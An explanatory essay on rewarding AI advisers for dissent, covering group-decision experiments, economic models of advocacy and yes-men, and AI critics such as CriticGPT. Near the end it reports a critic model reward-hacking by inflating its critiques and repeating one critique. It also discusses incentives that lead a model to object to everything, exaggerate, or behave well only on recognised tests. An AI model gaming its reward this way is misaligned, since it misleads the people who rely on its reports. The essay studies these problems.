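Researchers need a task with a right answer to test whether a language model improves decisions. Two recent experiments used hidden profiles, which are tasks that a group can solve only by pooling what its members know. One found a large improvement and the other found none.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the successful experiment, led from Northwestern University, with 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group had to pick the best of three candidates for a faculty post. Everyone knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member saw only six of each candidate's ten ratings. A third of the groups worked alone, a third had an AI assistant that posted to the whole group, and in the remaining third each member had a private assistant.

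Whenever someone posted a message, the assistant used GPT-5 to score three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member and a devil's-advocate message. If the highest score was above 70, the assistant carried out that intervention. The devil's-advocate score rose when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. In a devil's-advocate message, the assistant named the group's favourite candidate and argued for a rival. GPT-5 was not told which candidate was best.

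All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups that worked without an assistant (32.6%), and in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) in each of the two assisted conditions. It is unknown how much of this gain came from dissent, because no group received devil's-advocate messages without the other two interventions. Nearly everyone saw a summary. Devil's-advocate messages reached 76% of the people with a shared assistant and 56% of those with a private one. The two conditions did equally well, so there is no sign that more dissent helped, although the conditions also differed in other ways.

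A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, so anything that helped members agree could raise the score. Assisted groups posted nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate and were much more likely to vote unanimously. A summary that lists every candidate's ratings side by side seems the simpler explanation, though a devil's advocate could conceivably contribute if people settle more firmly on a choice after hearing the case against it.

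Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research asked 281 groups of five to choose a city to host a sporting event (*Bringing Everyone to the Table*). Some groups had no help, some saw a reminder to share information and some had a human facilitator. In 70 groups the facilitator was GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds, drew out quiet members and kept track of pros and cons, but did not play devil's advocate.

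GPT-4o got people to share more facts. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than unaided groups did, and every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39% of unaided groups. But only 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31% of unaided groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the groups with GPT-4o had added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city, so many evidently had enough information on the screen but still chose another.

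Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with the Northwestern result. Each Microsoft participant's facts favoured the same wrong city, so all five group members started out in agreement and had to talk one another out of it. In the Northwestern groups, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so no wrong answer started with a majority. Northwestern participants also knew the exact rule for identifying the best candidate and could earn a bonus for doing so. Microsoft participants were paid a flat fee and had to judge for themselves how to weigh attributes such as friendly residents and high humidity. The Northwestern assistant also used a newer model and could choose when to speak.

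The devil's advocate is another difference that could explain the results, but neither experiment tests whether an advocate helps a group that shares a wrong favourite. Such a group needs to hear the case for another option. Córdova and colleagues did not give their groups a shared wrong favourite, and Alsobay and colleagues did not give theirs an advocate. The prime minister's situation looks more like Microsoft's, because her ministers all like the plan and may well hear about the gap in the tax register but give it too little weight.

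### What people knew about the machine's role

None of these studies repeats Nemeth's comparison of sincere and assigned dissent with an AI as the dissenter. That would require showing the same AI objection to two sets of people, telling one set that the AI had been instructed to object and the other that the objection was its own assessment.

The two experiments differed in whether they disclosed the devil's-advocate role to participants. Chiang and colleagues told participants that a devil's advocate powered by a language model would join them, and its messages appeared next to a red skull. In the Northwestern experiment, the prompt forbade the model to reveal what type of intervention it was making, so a devil's-advocate message looked like any other remark from the assistant. The gain was larger with the undisclosed role, but the experiments differed in so many other ways that we can't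 infer anything about the effect of disclosure from this.

Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints" without anyone in the group having to risk being disliked. The model did spare people that risk, but it opposed its target regardless of the case, so its dissent was assigned, like that of the devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments.

How much the label matters may depend on what people expect from an AI. If they assume that a language model has no opinions, telling them that it was assigned to object may do little to make its objections less persuasive, because they never thought it was sincere. If they normally treat its remarks as an impartial assessment, the same disclosure could make the objections much less persuasive. Chiang and colleagues observed that participants often treated the advocate as a person and responded to it emotionally,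 which suggests that the label could matter but does not settle the question.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could instruct a model to object and keep only the objections it also supports when asked neutrally. They could then truthfully tell one group of people that the model was instructed to object, and another that it supports the objection. They could tell a third group that the model's training had rewarded it for objecting, which is what the prime minister would know about her adviser.

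### What repeated objections cost

People can tire of an AI advocate quickly. A senior in the study by Lee and colleagues called it a useful trigger at first, but said that as the discussion went on, "the more I felt like I kind of tended to ignore it". Each discussion lasted only 20 minutes, and the system had a filter against repeating itself, so repetitive wording can't be the whole explanation. A junior thought it was better to save the energy and decide without the AI if the outcome would be the same either way. In the RiskComp experiment, the advocate sometimes repeated an argument, and some participants stopped answering it. One wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". They also made fun of it when it kept asking about facts that the profiles did not contain.

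Workload questionnaires detect little of this. Lee and colleagues measured a non-significant rise from 3.93 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale, and Córdova and colleagues found no difference between assisted and unaided groups. In the RiskComp experiment, the only workload item that differed across conditions was how well people thought they had done. The groups with the interactive advocate against RiskComp made the most accurate decisions but rated their own performance lowest, although the difference was significant against only one other condition.

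Those groups also found information from their teammates less useful, rating it 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups with no advocate. Their discussions were about 200 words longer, and Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant debate caused some discomfort or discord. Yet satisfaction with the advocate itself did not differ significantly between the four versions.

The juniors and seniors, by contrast, were happier with an advocate than without one. One likely reason is that each of their groups included someone who already disagreed and welcomed the support. Another is tone, since their advocate expressed empathy for a view before questioning it.

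Interruptions have drawbacks even when they contain no disagreement. Participants in the Microsoft experiment rated GPT-4o as more distracting than human facilitators, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, though they found neither very distracting. GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the humans' messages. Some people felt rushed, or felt singled out when GPT-4o called on them by name. Still, after ten minutes, participants tended to say they would like the same kind of facilitation next time as they had just had.

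Whether people would keep using a tool that objects is much less clear. Córdova and colleagues asked participants whether they would use the assistant again, and the shared assistant scored 0.31 points higher than the private one on a five-point scale. But both versions played devil's advocate, so the answers don't show whether the objections made people more or less willing to use it. None of these studies followed anyone beyond a single session. Lee and colleagues propose a model of longer use in which moderate challenge improves decisions, which makes people more satisfied and readier to be challenged again, while too much challenge overloads them until they no longer want the tool. They state that they have not tested the model.

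A prime minister might consult her adviser every working day. If she loses interest as fast as that senior did, she could be skimming its objections by the time it gets to the tax register. The Northwestern system's prompt made objections less frequent by lowering the devil's-advocate score when the assistant had played that role within the last five messages or so, or when members already disagreed among themselves. A flat bonus for each objection would encourage an adviser to object more often, because it would get no reward for holding back.

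## How a bonus for objecting changes what an objection tells the listener

Suppose the prime minister puts 100 plans to her adviser, and 30 of them have a serious flaw like the hole in the tax register. The adviser notices the flaw in 24 of those 30 plans (80%) and wrongly suspects 7 of the 70 sound ones (10%). If it objects only to the plans it suspects, she hears 31 objections, of which 24 are right.

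An objection therefore raises the chance that a plan is flawed from 30% to 24/31, or 77%. The adviser stays silent about the other 69 plans, 6 of which are flawed, so silence lowers the chance to 8.7%.

Suppose her government loses 2 points of public support when she launches a flawed plan and 1 point when she shelves a sound one. If p is the chance that a plan is flawed, launching it loses 2p points on average and shelving it loses 1 − p, so she should shelve any plan with p above one third. Without an adviser, she would launch all 100 plans and lose 60 points. With the honest adviser, she shelves 31 plans, losing 7 points on the sound ones among them and 12 on the 6 flawed plans she launches. The advice reduces her loss from 60 points to 19.

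### A flat bonus

Now suppose the adviser earns a fixed bonus for each objection and nothing for anything else. It objects to all 100 plans. Since 30 of them are flawed, a plan it objects to has a 30% chance of being flawed, the same as before she asked. The adviser still notices the same 24 flaws, and might well list them if someone asked when objecting earned nothing, but she can no longer use its objections to identify those plans.

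A trusting principal who doesn't know about the bonus takes every objection to mean a 77% chance of a flaw. She shelves all 100 plans and loses 70 points, which is worse than having no adviser. Because she launches nothing, she has no results to learn from and may go on trusting the adviser for years.

A sceptical principal knows about the bonus and ignores the objections. She launches every plan and loses 60 points, as she would have without an adviser. Her reasoning is correct at every step and protects her from false objections, but she can't identify the true ones, so she still launches the 24 plans whose flaws her adviser had noticed.

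Training might not push the adviser to object to every plan. Suppose it objects to its 31 suspects and to a random third of the others, which adds 23 plans, 2 of them flawed. A plan it objects to now has a 48% chance of being flawed (26 out of 54), while a plan it lets pass still has an 8.7% chance. A principal in this position should pay more attention to what the adviser lets pass than to what it criticises. A rule that requires a counterargument in every answer would remove the more reliable of these two signals.

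### Adding pay for accuracy

Developers could make false objections costly. Suppose the adviser earns 1 for a correct objection, loses 1 for a false one and gets 0 for silence, and also earns a bonus b for any objection. If it thinks a plan has probability p of being flawed, its expected pay for objecting is

p(1 + b) + (1 − p)(−1 + b) = 2p − 1 + b

Objecting beats silence when this is above zero, so the adviser objects if p exceeds (1 − b)/2. With no bonus, it objects to plans that are more likely flawed than sound. Each increase of 0.1 in the bonus lowers the threshold by five percentage points.

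In the example, the adviser's own probability is 77% for the plans it suspects and 8.7% for the others. When the bonus b rises above about 0.83, the threshold falls below 8.7% and the adviser objects to every plan. Raising the bonus from 0.80 to 0.85 therefore increases its objections from 31 to 100.

The drop is this sudden only because the adviser has just two levels of suspicion. Suppose that among the 69 plans it does not suspect, it has slight doubts about 20, of which 4 are flawed, and almost none about the other 49, of which 2 are flawed. A bonus above 0.6 then makes it object to the 20 doubtful plans as well, and the chance of a flaw after an objection falls to 55%. A bonus above about 0.92 makes it object to the other 49 too, and the chance falls back to 30%. A real adviser has many levels of suspicion, so its objections would become less informative gradually, and the principal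 might not notice.

A small bonus can be useful for setting how cautious the adviser is. The prime minister loses twice as much from a flawed launch as from a needless delay, so she wants to hear about any plan with more than a one-in-three chance of a flaw. A bonus of one third gives the adviser that same threshold for objecting. The adviser then earns 1.33 for a correct objection and loses 0.67 for a false one, which matches the two-to-one ratio of her losses.

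The bonus also affects whether the adviser looks for flaws. If it doesn't examine a plan, it knows only that 30% of plans are flawed, so it must either stay silent or object blindly. Examining plans lets it object only to the flawed ones, and the last column of the table gives the average extra reward per plan from doing so.

| Bonus b | Objects if p exceeds | Objections per 100 plans | Chance of a flaw after an objection | Gain from examining a plan |
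|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31 | 77% | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 30% | 31 | 77% | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 31 | 77% | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 31 | 77% | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 100 | 30% | 0 |

Raising the bonus up to 0.4 gives the adviser more reason to examine the plan, because each flaw it finds earns more reward. Above 0.4, objecting without reading the plan also increases its reward, so the advantage of reading shrinks. At 0.8, an adviser that had read the plan would still object honestly, but reading adds only 0.02 to its reward. If developers penalise long reasoning even slightly, it will skip the annexes and object to everything. The practical limit on the bonus is therefore well below 0.83.

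### Asking for a probability

A yes-or-no objection hides how worried the adviser is. Developers could instead have it state a probability q that the plan is flawed and pay it by a proper scoring rule, which is a payment whose expected value is highest when the adviser states the probability it actually holds. The best known is the quadratic or Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. In one version, the adviser earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the plan turns out flawed and 1 − q² if it turns out sound. Its expected pay is

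1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(p − q). It is positive while q is below p and negative above it, so the adviser does best by stating q = p.

Now add a bonus bq, which pays more for a more alarming number. The slope becomes 2(p − q) + b, which is zero at

q = p + b/2

The adviser therefore exaggerates by b/2 for every plan. With b at 0.2, it puts the suspected plans at 87% instead of 77% and the others at about 19% instead of 9%. A prime minister who knows the bonus can subtract ten percentage points from each figure to recover the honest probabilities.

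At a bonus of 0.9, the yes-or-no adviser objects to all 100 plans, so knowing the bonus doesn't help the listener work out which ones it suspects. The adviser that states probabilities gives 100% for the plans it suspects and about 54% for the others, so she can still tell them apart. Some detail is lost, because a probability can't go above 100% and the adviser would give that figure for any plan it thought more than 55% likely to be flawed. But the two groups become indistinguishable only when the bonus reaches about 1.83.

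If the listener does not know the bonus, she can estimate it from past cases. If an adviser's stated probabilities of a flaw average 40% but 30% of the plans turn out flawed, the adviser is exaggerating by ten percentage points on average. She should make this comparison separately for high and low probabilities, because a trained model will follow the formula only roughly and may exaggerate some probabilities more than others.

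### Finding out which plans were flawed

Accuracy pay fails if the prime minister shelves every plan the adviser objects to, because nobody then learns which of those plans were flawed. The adviser never earns 1 or loses 1, so the scheme goes back to being a flat bonus for objecting. Since staying silent still earns nothing, the adviser does best by objecting to every plan, however small the bonus.

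She could have officials investigate a random tenth of the plans that draw objections and multiply the accuracy payments for those plans by ten. The average incentive would be the same as if they investigated every one. Developers could also plant flaws in test plans, though an adviser that can recognise tests may behave well only on them. Repeated dealings help when outcomes become known. *A Theory of Advocates*, an economic model of a planner who takes advice from someone known to be biased, finds that the planner learns over time how accurate the advocate is, which weakens the advocate's incentive to distort.

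Developers often score objections with a judge instead of the outcome, and the judge's mistakes then act as a hidden bonus. With no official bonus, an adviser gains on average by objecting if the judge is more likely than not to uphold the objection. Suppose the judge upholds every correct objection but also some false ones. If it upholds more than 45% of false objections, the adviser gains on average by objecting even to plans with an 8.7% chance of a flaw. An official bonus of 0.4 lowers that threshold to 23%. Both OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults in code, and Google DeepMind's debate-trained critic received their rewards from judges who could be wrong.

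### Advisers who agree, and principals who contradict

If nobody ever learns the truth, the principal may have only her own opinion to judge advice by. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this is enough to make subordinates agree with her even when she wants honesty. The economist Robin Hanson explains the mechanism in *Why Yes Men*. A boss needs to estimate some number, has a rough estimate of her own and employs someone who can find a better one by working at it. She can't observe the work, and neither of them will ever learn the true number, so to make him work she has to pay him according to how close his estimate comes to hers. But then he also gains by finding out what she thinks and shading his answer towards it.

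The employee does not want to flatter anyone, and the pressure to conform comes entirely from the firm's use of incentive pay to make him work. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep the employee honest, even though he will work less. Ranking employees against one another does not reliably solve the problem. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, find that competition can also lead employees to agree too much with preconceived ideas.

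Hanson doubts this explains most real yes-men. In the model, a boss should hide her opinion until the employee has reported, but real bosses with yes-men usually announce theirs. He suspects they want the agreement, partly because their own superiors judge them by it. A prime minister who does want honesty should still ask what is wrong with the plan before mentioning that she likes it.

In the 100-plans example, an adviser paid to match the opinion of a prime minister who likes all her plans approves every one. An approval then leaves the chance of a flaw at 30%, just as an objection did under the flat bonus. This suggests that a dissent reward is better justified when it offsets a known preference for agreement. Suppose raters take 0.7 off the adviser's pay whenever it objects. Even with accuracy pay, it will then object only if p exceeds 85%, so it never objects. A bonus of 0.7 cancels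 the deduction and restores the 31 honest objections. The developers need not set the bonus exactly, since any value between about 0.15 and 1.53 gives the same 31, provided that the adviser examines the plans. Without accuracy pay, however, a bonus slightly smaller than the deduction would stop the adviser from objecting, and one slightly larger would make it object to everything.

People also contradict others for reasons of their own. Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* models a subordinate who receives an instruction and has private evidence about whether it is right. The instruction itself contains information, which gives him a good reason to conform. But if only he knows how accurate his evidence is, he may disobey to make it seem accurate. The prime minister should therefore discount some human dissent as well, even when nobody has assigned or paid for it.

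The principal can have the same vanity. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, finds that decision makers who care about their reputations contradict other people's recommendations too often. Some refuse to consult anyone, although advice is free. In her model, even advisers who care only about getting a good outcome bias their recommendations to compensate, because they expect to be overruled. An adviser could thus learn to exaggerate without any dissent reward, because its principal likes to show that she knows better. *Strategic Consultation in the Presence of Career Concerns* (2000) uses the same mechanism and reaches these results without assuming that the decision maker and adviser compete for a job or for pay.

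### An adviser who really disagrees

Che and Kartik (2009) ask in *Opinions as Incentives* whether a decision maker gains from an adviser who disagrees with her, even if he is no cleverer than one who agrees. Their adviser wants the same outcome as she does but starts with a different belief about the facts, and both know this. He can work to find evidence, which he can hide but not falsify. She can't pay him according to what he finds.

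Suppose the prime minister believes that poor households need €200 each to make up for the lost subsidy, and the adviser believes they need €300. Without a survey, she would pay €200, which he considers €100 too little. If they ran a survey, each would move halfway from their starting belief to its result, so their disagreement would shrink to €50 whatever the result. He expects a result of about €300, which would raise her payment to about €250.

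Che and Kartik measure losses by the square of the error, so the part of the adviser's loss that comes from the disagreement falls from 10,000 (100²) to 2,500 (50²). Like-minded and disagreeing advisers both gain from knowing more, but only the disagreeing adviser has this extra reason to run the survey.

He also works harder to avoid arriving with nothing to show the prime minister. If the survey supports a somewhat lower payment, he will be tempted to hide the result, although he would reveal one so low that it convinced him too. The prime minister understands this, so when he arrives with nothing, she suspects that he is hiding something and sets the payment below €200.

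A larger disagreement therefore makes the adviser look harder for evidence but also hide more of it. If effort were fixed, she would do best with an adviser who agreed with her. When effort responds to incentives, Che and Kartik prove that some disagreement is always better than none, because a slight disagreement brings a real gain in effort and almost no hiding. The gain depends on her keeping the decision, because an adviser who could set the payment himself would not need to persuade anyone and would look for less evidence.

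The bonus for objecting does not create such an adviser. Che and Kartik also consider an adviser who shares the prime minister's belief that households need €200 but would like the government to pay €300 anyway. He expects the survey to come out at about €200, so he doesn't expect it to persuade her. If the result will be public, his preference gives him no extra reason to run the survey. If he can hide the result, he works somewhat harder but also hides more. In their numerical example, an adviser with a mild preference of this kind leaves the decision maker worse off than one with no preference, and only a strong preference can leave her better off.

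A dissent reward gives an AI an incentive to object but doesn't make it believe the plan is wrong, so the AI resembles the second adviser more than the first. The reward could still strengthen an existing disagreement. In the theoretical model, a preference increases an adviser's effort if it agrees with his belief and reduces it if it conflicts. That may help explain why escalation fell in human groups that had both a devil's advocate and a real difference of opinion. It also suggests that a bonus would help more with an AI that already doubts the plan than with one that thinks it is sound.

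There are limits to how much disagreement a decision maker should want from an adviser. If she is unsure of his competence, she may take surprising evidence as a sign that he is incompetent. An adviser whose views are very different from hers expects this and makes less effort. Che and Kartik therefore predict milder disagreement where expertise is less well established, which would apply to a newly installed AI adviser.

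Whether a contrarian adviser is better also depends on which states of the world the decision maker thinks are likely. *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) compares contrarians, whose preferences lean against her initial choice, with conformists, whose preferences lean towards it. If advisers are fully informed or can easily learn fine detail, the contrarian is better when two opposite states are both likely, and the conformist is better when the most likely states lie near the middle. If only coarse information is available, the contrarian is better because he acquires more of it on average.

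### When paid partisanship helps

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes the best economic case for paying people to take sides. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends that model. In the model, a decision maker can move in one direction, move in the opposite direction or keep the status quo, and there may be evidence for either move. Finding it takes effort that she can't verify. A contract can't refer to the evidence either, so she has to base pay on her final decision.

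Suppose a prime minister may raise or cut a cash payment. Searching for evidence on either side costs a researcher 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. If she hires one researcher and pays him a fee only when she changes the payment, searching one side gives him a 40% chance of earning it. Searching both sides raises that chance only to 48%, because 16% of the time he finds evidence for both and she leaves the payment unchanged. The fee has to be 12.5 to make the second search worthwhile, so she pays 6 on average for work that costs him 2. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no fee would be large enough to make him search both sides.

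Now suppose she hires two people and pays one only if the payment rises and the other only if it falls. Each is paid when his own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A fee of about 4.2 is enough for each, so she pays 2 in total on average, exactly what the work costs. Neither advocate is impartial, but she gets both searches for a third of the price. *Partisan Advocates* also finds that people who are partisan to begin with cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially under this arrangement.

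A bonus for objecting leaves out most of what makes advocacy work. It rewards only one side of the question, and it rewards speaking, whereas an advocate earns nothing unless the evidence moves the decision. Opposition also helps a principal who takes what she hears at face value. Beniers and colleagues cite a model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which informed parties can hide evidence but can't falsify it. A sophisticated principal draws conclusions from their silence, while an unsophisticated one learns only what somebody tells her, so she benefits from several parties who want different things.

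The two sides can argue in turn. In many European countries, a spending ministry first argues for a larger budget and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut it. Beniers and colleagues show that this order can save money when the search for evidence takes time. If both sides search at once and one finds something early, the other loses hope of winning and stops unless it is also paid when the status quo survives. That payment sometimes goes to people who have done nothing. When the critic goes second, the decision maker can set the critic's reward after seeing the first side's evidence, but the decision is slower or based on less information. An AI critic that reads a finished proposal is in the finance ministry's position, and its developers could likewise make its reward depend on the strength of the case it has to answer.

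In a laboratory experiment by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey (*Information Gatekeepers*), two adversaries spent resources on public evidence to sway a decision maker. Theory predicts that when evidence becomes more expensive for one adversary, that one will collect less and the other will collect more. Participants behaved roughly this way, making mistakes about 15% of the time. This is a reason to avoid uneven contests. If the prime minister's plan has a well-funded ministry behind it and a single cheap model against it, most of the evidence will come from the ministry.

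Rewarding an adviser for taking a side is worthwhile only if evidence is hard to find. If the adviser already has the evidence, the reward only gives it a reason to hide some of it. A language model can read every annex of the fuel subsidy plan in a minute, so it may not need the reward to do that. Comparing the tax register with a household survey takes more work, so the reward might make a difference there.

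These models also assume that nobody can forge evidence, but language models can invent a statistic as easily as quote one. The assumption becomes reasonable again when the principal can check the claim. Suppose the adviser on a flat bonus objects to all 100 plans but has to name a specific flaw each time, and officials can establish whether that flaw exists. The adviser names a real flaw in 24 plans. The officials confirm those and dismiss the other 76 objections, so the prime minister learns as much as the honest adviser would have told her. However, the officials have to make 100 checks instead of 31. If they tire of checking after the first few dozen false alarms, they will miss the real flaws in later plans.

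## CriticGPT and later critics rewarded for finding faults

Objections to computer code are easier to check than objections to policy, because a claimed bug points to particular lines and someone who knows the language can usually tell whether it is real. This is one reason OpenAI chose code for CriticGPT, which it presented in June 2024. CriticGPT is a language model from the GPT-4 family that reads a programming question and a proposed answer, quotes passages of the answer and comments on what is wrong with each. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes it as help for the contractors whose ratings train ChatGPT, since people can no longer judge such answers reliably by themselves.

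### Planting bugs to train a critic

To train a critic on people's ratings, OpenAI needed contractors to agree on which critiques were good. They often disagreed about critiques of ordinary faulty code because they had no shared account of its faults. OpenAI avoided this problem by having contractors insert the faults themselves.

Contractors took answers that ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug to each and explained the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs hard to find, OpenAI asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts.

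The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and the fourth the contractor's own explanation. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how concise it was. The contractor also scored each critique's overall quality relative to the other three.

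OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these overall scores, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT therefore earned no reward simply for objecting. OpenAI told contractors to prefer accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks, so a false alarm could lower the reward if the contractor noticed it.

Critics that OpenAI trained only on unaltered code did far worse than those trained on code with planted bugs, even at finding natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because disagreement among the contractors made the reward model less accurate.

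### How well CriticGPT did

OpenAI compared CriticGPT with ChatGPT prompted to write critiques and with human reviewers from its pool of contractors. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors judged the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

On code with planted bugs, the judges preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and the models caught many more of the bugs. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced on its own and a contractor had already noticed, the judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human reviewers' in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in the same share. The human reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and sometimes because they did not know the software library involved.

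The margin is smaller on natural bugs partly because people find these more easily. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on planted bugs, and it learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. Developers who plant errors in policy documents to train an adviser could have the same problem. If they plant gaps in registers and wrong totals, the adviser may become very good at finding those but overlook a plan that breaks a treaty.

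Comments from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors with a harder task, which was to decide within 20 minutes which of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem was correct.

Both of the main test sets contained only faulty code, so they don't measure how often CriticGPT objects to a sound answer. The closest evidence comes from answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on many of these answers, and whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating to only 6%.

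An objection from CriticGPT was informative, since contractors reported a serious fault about four times as often after one. Part of the difference may come from the critiques themselves, which can help a contractor notice a real fault or persuade them of one that isn't there. In 76% of the cases where CriticGPT objected, the contractor thought the problem was minor or nonexistent.

OpenAI also trained separate models to classify code as altered or unaltered. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. This complicates the test for authentic dissent, because a model may find a fault while writing a critique that it would miss if asked neutrally for a probability. Evaluators should let the adviser examine the case in detail before asking for a probability, or they may mistake real discoveries for manufactured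 objections.

### A weight for each highlighted passage

Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT rather cautious. It made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but its critiques of naturally occurring bugs could be less complete. McAleese and colleagues attribute this incompleteness partly to caution and partly to CriticGPT having had less training. CriticGPT made fewer false claims and wrote more complete critiques than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

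To get longer critiques without retraining the model, OpenAI used a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which has four rounds. In the first, a program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, which forces CriticGPT to pick a passage of the code and comment on it. The program collects four versions, has the reward model score them and keeps the best two. In each of the next three rounds, it forces a further quotation onto both survivors, collects four versions of each and again keeps the best two. That makes 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques of varying length. From all 28, the program picks the one with the highest value of

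reward-model score + w × number of highlighted passages

where w, the length modifier, is a number that the developers choose.

The length modifier, w, works as an adjustable bonus for each objection, counted by highlighted passages. Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a critique with two highlights, 0.7 to one with four, and 0.3 to one with five. With w at 0, the program picks the critique with two highlights. With w at 0.2, the totals are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.3, so it picks the one with four. With w at 0.5, the totals are 2.0, 2.7 and 2.8, so it picks the one with five, even though the reward model gave it the lowest score.

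OpenAI tried four values of w, which gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlights, and used the four-highlight setting for most of its results. Higher values produced more critiques that covered every severe problem, but also more nitpicks and invented bugs. Throughout the project, models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting is best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate set of training data for each.

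One published critique shows what the extra comments can look like. ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only from a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with that name, and CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading and that its error messages might expose sensitive information. OpenAI concedes that CriticGPT overstated the severity of the last two issues. A programmer would have to work out which of the three comments was urgent.

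The length modifier can't teach CriticGPT to object to everything, as a large bonus during training could, because it affects only the choice among critiques CriticGPT has already written. Developers can also lower it at any time. The forced quotations are more of a concern. Every candidate critique begins with one, so even with the modifier at 0, there is no candidate that simply says the code is fine. If the code is sound, this has much the same effect as requiring a counterargument in every answer.

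### Human reviewers as a filter

OpenAI also gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a first draft of their own review. The contractors often deleted comments, and less often reworded them or added new ones. Their critiques were more complete than those of unaided people. They also contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, though still more than those of unaided people. CriticGPT alone made more false claims than contractors using its drafts did at the same level of completeness, whatever the setting of w.

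Overall, the judges preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human critiques in 60% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to them in 63%, a difference small enough to be chance. The contractors were therefore fairly good at removing false objections but added little that CriticGPT had missed. Having the AI raise objections and people remove the false ones would still suit the prime minister's officials, if they have the time and data to check the adviser's claims about the tax register.

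### Paying for recall

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba faced the trade-off between real and false objections during training. Their paper, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studies models that read two answers to a question, critique both and choose the better one. Developers usually reward only the choice, but with two options, a model can easily choose correctly for bad reasons. When the models chose correctly, their critiques were still flawed 26% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

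The researchers therefore added a reward for writing critiques similar to those that people had written about the same answers. They could measure the similarity by recall, precision or F1, which combines the two.

Suppose experts have listed four serious flaws in the fuel subsidy plan, and an adviser raises five objections, three of which are on the list. Recall is the share of the listed flaws that the adviser found, here 3/4 or 75%. Precision is the share of its objections that are on the list, here 3/5 or 60%. F1 combines them:

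F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.67. F1 is low whenever either of its ingredients is low, as the other advisers in the table show.

| Adviser | Objections | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 5, of which 3 are right | 5 | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Raises 20, including all 4 flaws | 20 | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Raises only the flaw it is surest of | 1 | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |
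| Raises 5, of which 2 are right | 5 | 50% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Raises the same 5, then repeats a right one 5 times | 10 | 50% | 70% if repeats count | 0.58 |

A reward for recall scores the adviser with 20 objections highest, because it doesn't penalize the 16 false ones. Wang and colleagues tried this reward first, and their model learned to write too many critiques. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

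Recall had looked like an excellent measure before anyone trained a model on it. The researchers had judged 49 critiques by hand to see which automatic measure best matched their judgments. The most accurate version of recall matched 46 of the 49, one more than the most accurate version of F1. But none of the critiques came from a model trained to maximize recall, so the test could not show how easily a model could exploit recall by inflating the number of its critiques.

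The researchers switched to F1, giving their model an extra reward when its F1 score was above 0.5 and its choice was correct. After long training, the model learned to write the same critique over and over. Its responses became extremely long, the reward for its critiques rose implausibly and its choices got worse. Wang and colleagues do not explain why repetition increased the reward, but the last two rows of the table illustrate a possible explanation. If the scoring program counts each repetition as another correct objection, repetition raises precision without lowering recall, and in this example it raises the adviser's F1 score above 0.5.

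They responded by instructing the model comparing the critiques to first check for repeated arguments. This closes the loophole for word-for-word repetition, though a critic might still learn to disguise a repeated argument by rephrasing it.

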